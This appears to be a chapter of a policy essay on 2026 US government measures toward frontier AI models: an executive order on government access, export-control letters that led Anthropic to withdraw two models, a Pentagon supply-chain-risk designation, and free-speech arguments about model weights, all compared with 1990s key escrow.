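In the disputes of the 1990s, officials wanted keys. In 2026 the American government wanted early access to some models, stopped foreigners from using others, and objected to a developer's influence over a model the Pentagon used.

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Access lasts up to 30 days and ends when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. That may happen well before the public gets the model.

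The order does not define access, and it mentions neither weights nor deposits. A developer could presumably comply by giving officials an account on its own service. The order also calls for protection against insiders and theft of intellectual property, which would be just as necessary if the developer handed over files. It therefore leaves open whether officials would hold a copy of the model or only use it.

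It also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. It adds that sensitive details about models would accumulate in federal computer systems, where attackers might look for them. Abelson and colleagues had made the same objection to databases of escrowed keys.

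By October the administration had still not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer could matter to the British and Singaporean institutes that test American models. Nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model, but according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the review apparently leaves these models out, partly because of a campaign by NVIDIA and a group representing smaller technology companies.

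### Two models withdrawn in an evening

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic needed a licence to export either model or let any foreign national use it, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

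The government acted after a company, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

A second letter on 26 June let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Both models were available again on 1 July.

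The withdrawal was quick because both models ran under Anthropic's control. If custodians in several countries had held readable copies, the government would have had to reach each of them, and some would have been outside its jurisdiction.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that export law might control.

- Weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights of a model behind a website never leave the developer's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees and not ordinary users.
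- Some answers might count as controlled information if they helped somebody build or use a cyber weapon.
- Use of the running model is the hardest to fit, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not go that far.

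Mayer Brown, a law firm, notes that the Commerce Department had itself taken the narrower view in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to justify restricting foreigners from every country.

The Harvard Law Review essay considers whether using a model amounts to receiving it. A user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights. The government might reply that distillation lets users extract the model's abilities. The essay compares this to compiled software, which can be given to a foreigner in the United States without counting as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back to the source code. Direct access to weights, however, probably does count as a release of technology.

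The government could therefore probably restrict depositing readable weights with a custodian abroad, or with an American custodian whose foreign staff could open the file, more easily than it could restrict use of the model through a website. The Biden administration put some weights on the export control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. The letter to Anthropic suggests that officials could impose a similar requirement on a single company without making a new rule.

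The withdrawal also shows a weakness in escrow as insurance for customers. Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. If it had held a software escrow contract for the weights, it might have seemed entitled to claim them when it suddenly lost service. But the agent would presumably have had to refuse, because giving the weights to the employees in Canada would plainly have been an export.

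### A developer's influence as a supply risk

The Pentagon had a different complaint about Anthropic, which would not authorise the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human involvement. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the formal notice came on 4 March 2026, and the Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with the company and began removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon also required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

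A federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk on 25 September, by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national-security work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. A federal judge in California had found a parallel designation unlawful in August. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

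Anthropic had argued that it cannot control its models once they run in classified settings, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Even if Anthropic cannot control a deployed copy, it still designs the next version, so a customer that wants new models depends on the developer's goodwill even when it runs the current one on its own machines.

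The court did not consider who should hold the weights, but its reasoning could affect custody arrangements. OPAQUE's standard, for example, lets a developer stop a model on a customer's machines by refusing to renew permission. The developer would see this as protection against misuse, while a defence ministry might object that someone else could shut off its model. A full, readable copy would end the ministry's dependence on the developer, but the developer would lose its only technical means of enforcing its terms.

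Key escrow did not have this problem, because a deposited key opens old messages whether or not its owner approves of what the police are doing, and the police never need her to supply a new version.

### No duty to deposit

None of these measures required Anthropic or any other developer to deposit weights with anyone. Under the June order, developers may offer access. The export letters restricted who could use two models, and the supply-chain case concerned whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier. The Congressional Research Service describes earlier agreements that gave NIST access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also describes bills that would require testing or transparency, but mentions no duty to deposit weights.

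Proposals for stricter control can also work without a deposit. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and independently audit constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. An auditor could do much of that work at the developer's premises or through a secure enclave, without taking a copy of the weights. However, an audit would not keep a model available after its developer closed, so it cannot replace software escrow.

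### Whether weights are speech

A law requiring a licence to publish weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment, as encryption rules did in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled for him, partly because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did.

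Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights differ from source code because they function mainly as instructions for machines. People can read source code to learn how its writer thought about a problem, but nobody reads a trillion numbers for that purpose.

An article in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity, are built from it and consist of it, and so have a clear claim to be "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary. The article accepts that some regulation could pass this test.

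Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* treats AI systems as tools that people use to compose or refine what they want to express, or for unrelated purposes such as designing proteins. On this view, such tools get some protection, but less than speech itself, and a law that forbade AI systems to criticise the government would still be unconstitutional. This position seems the most persuasive of the three, because the same weights can draft a speech and find a flaw in a bank's software, and a government may have good reason to restrict only the second use.

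Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. In its lawsuit, Legion LegalTech also argues that Fable falls under an exemption in sanctions law that shields "informational materials" from some government controls.

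A developer required to deposit a confidential copy of its weights could still publish them or keep them private, so the objection to licensing would presumably carry less force. The developer would be more likely to complain that the government was taking its most valuable property, and a court might then ask who could open the copy and for what purpose.
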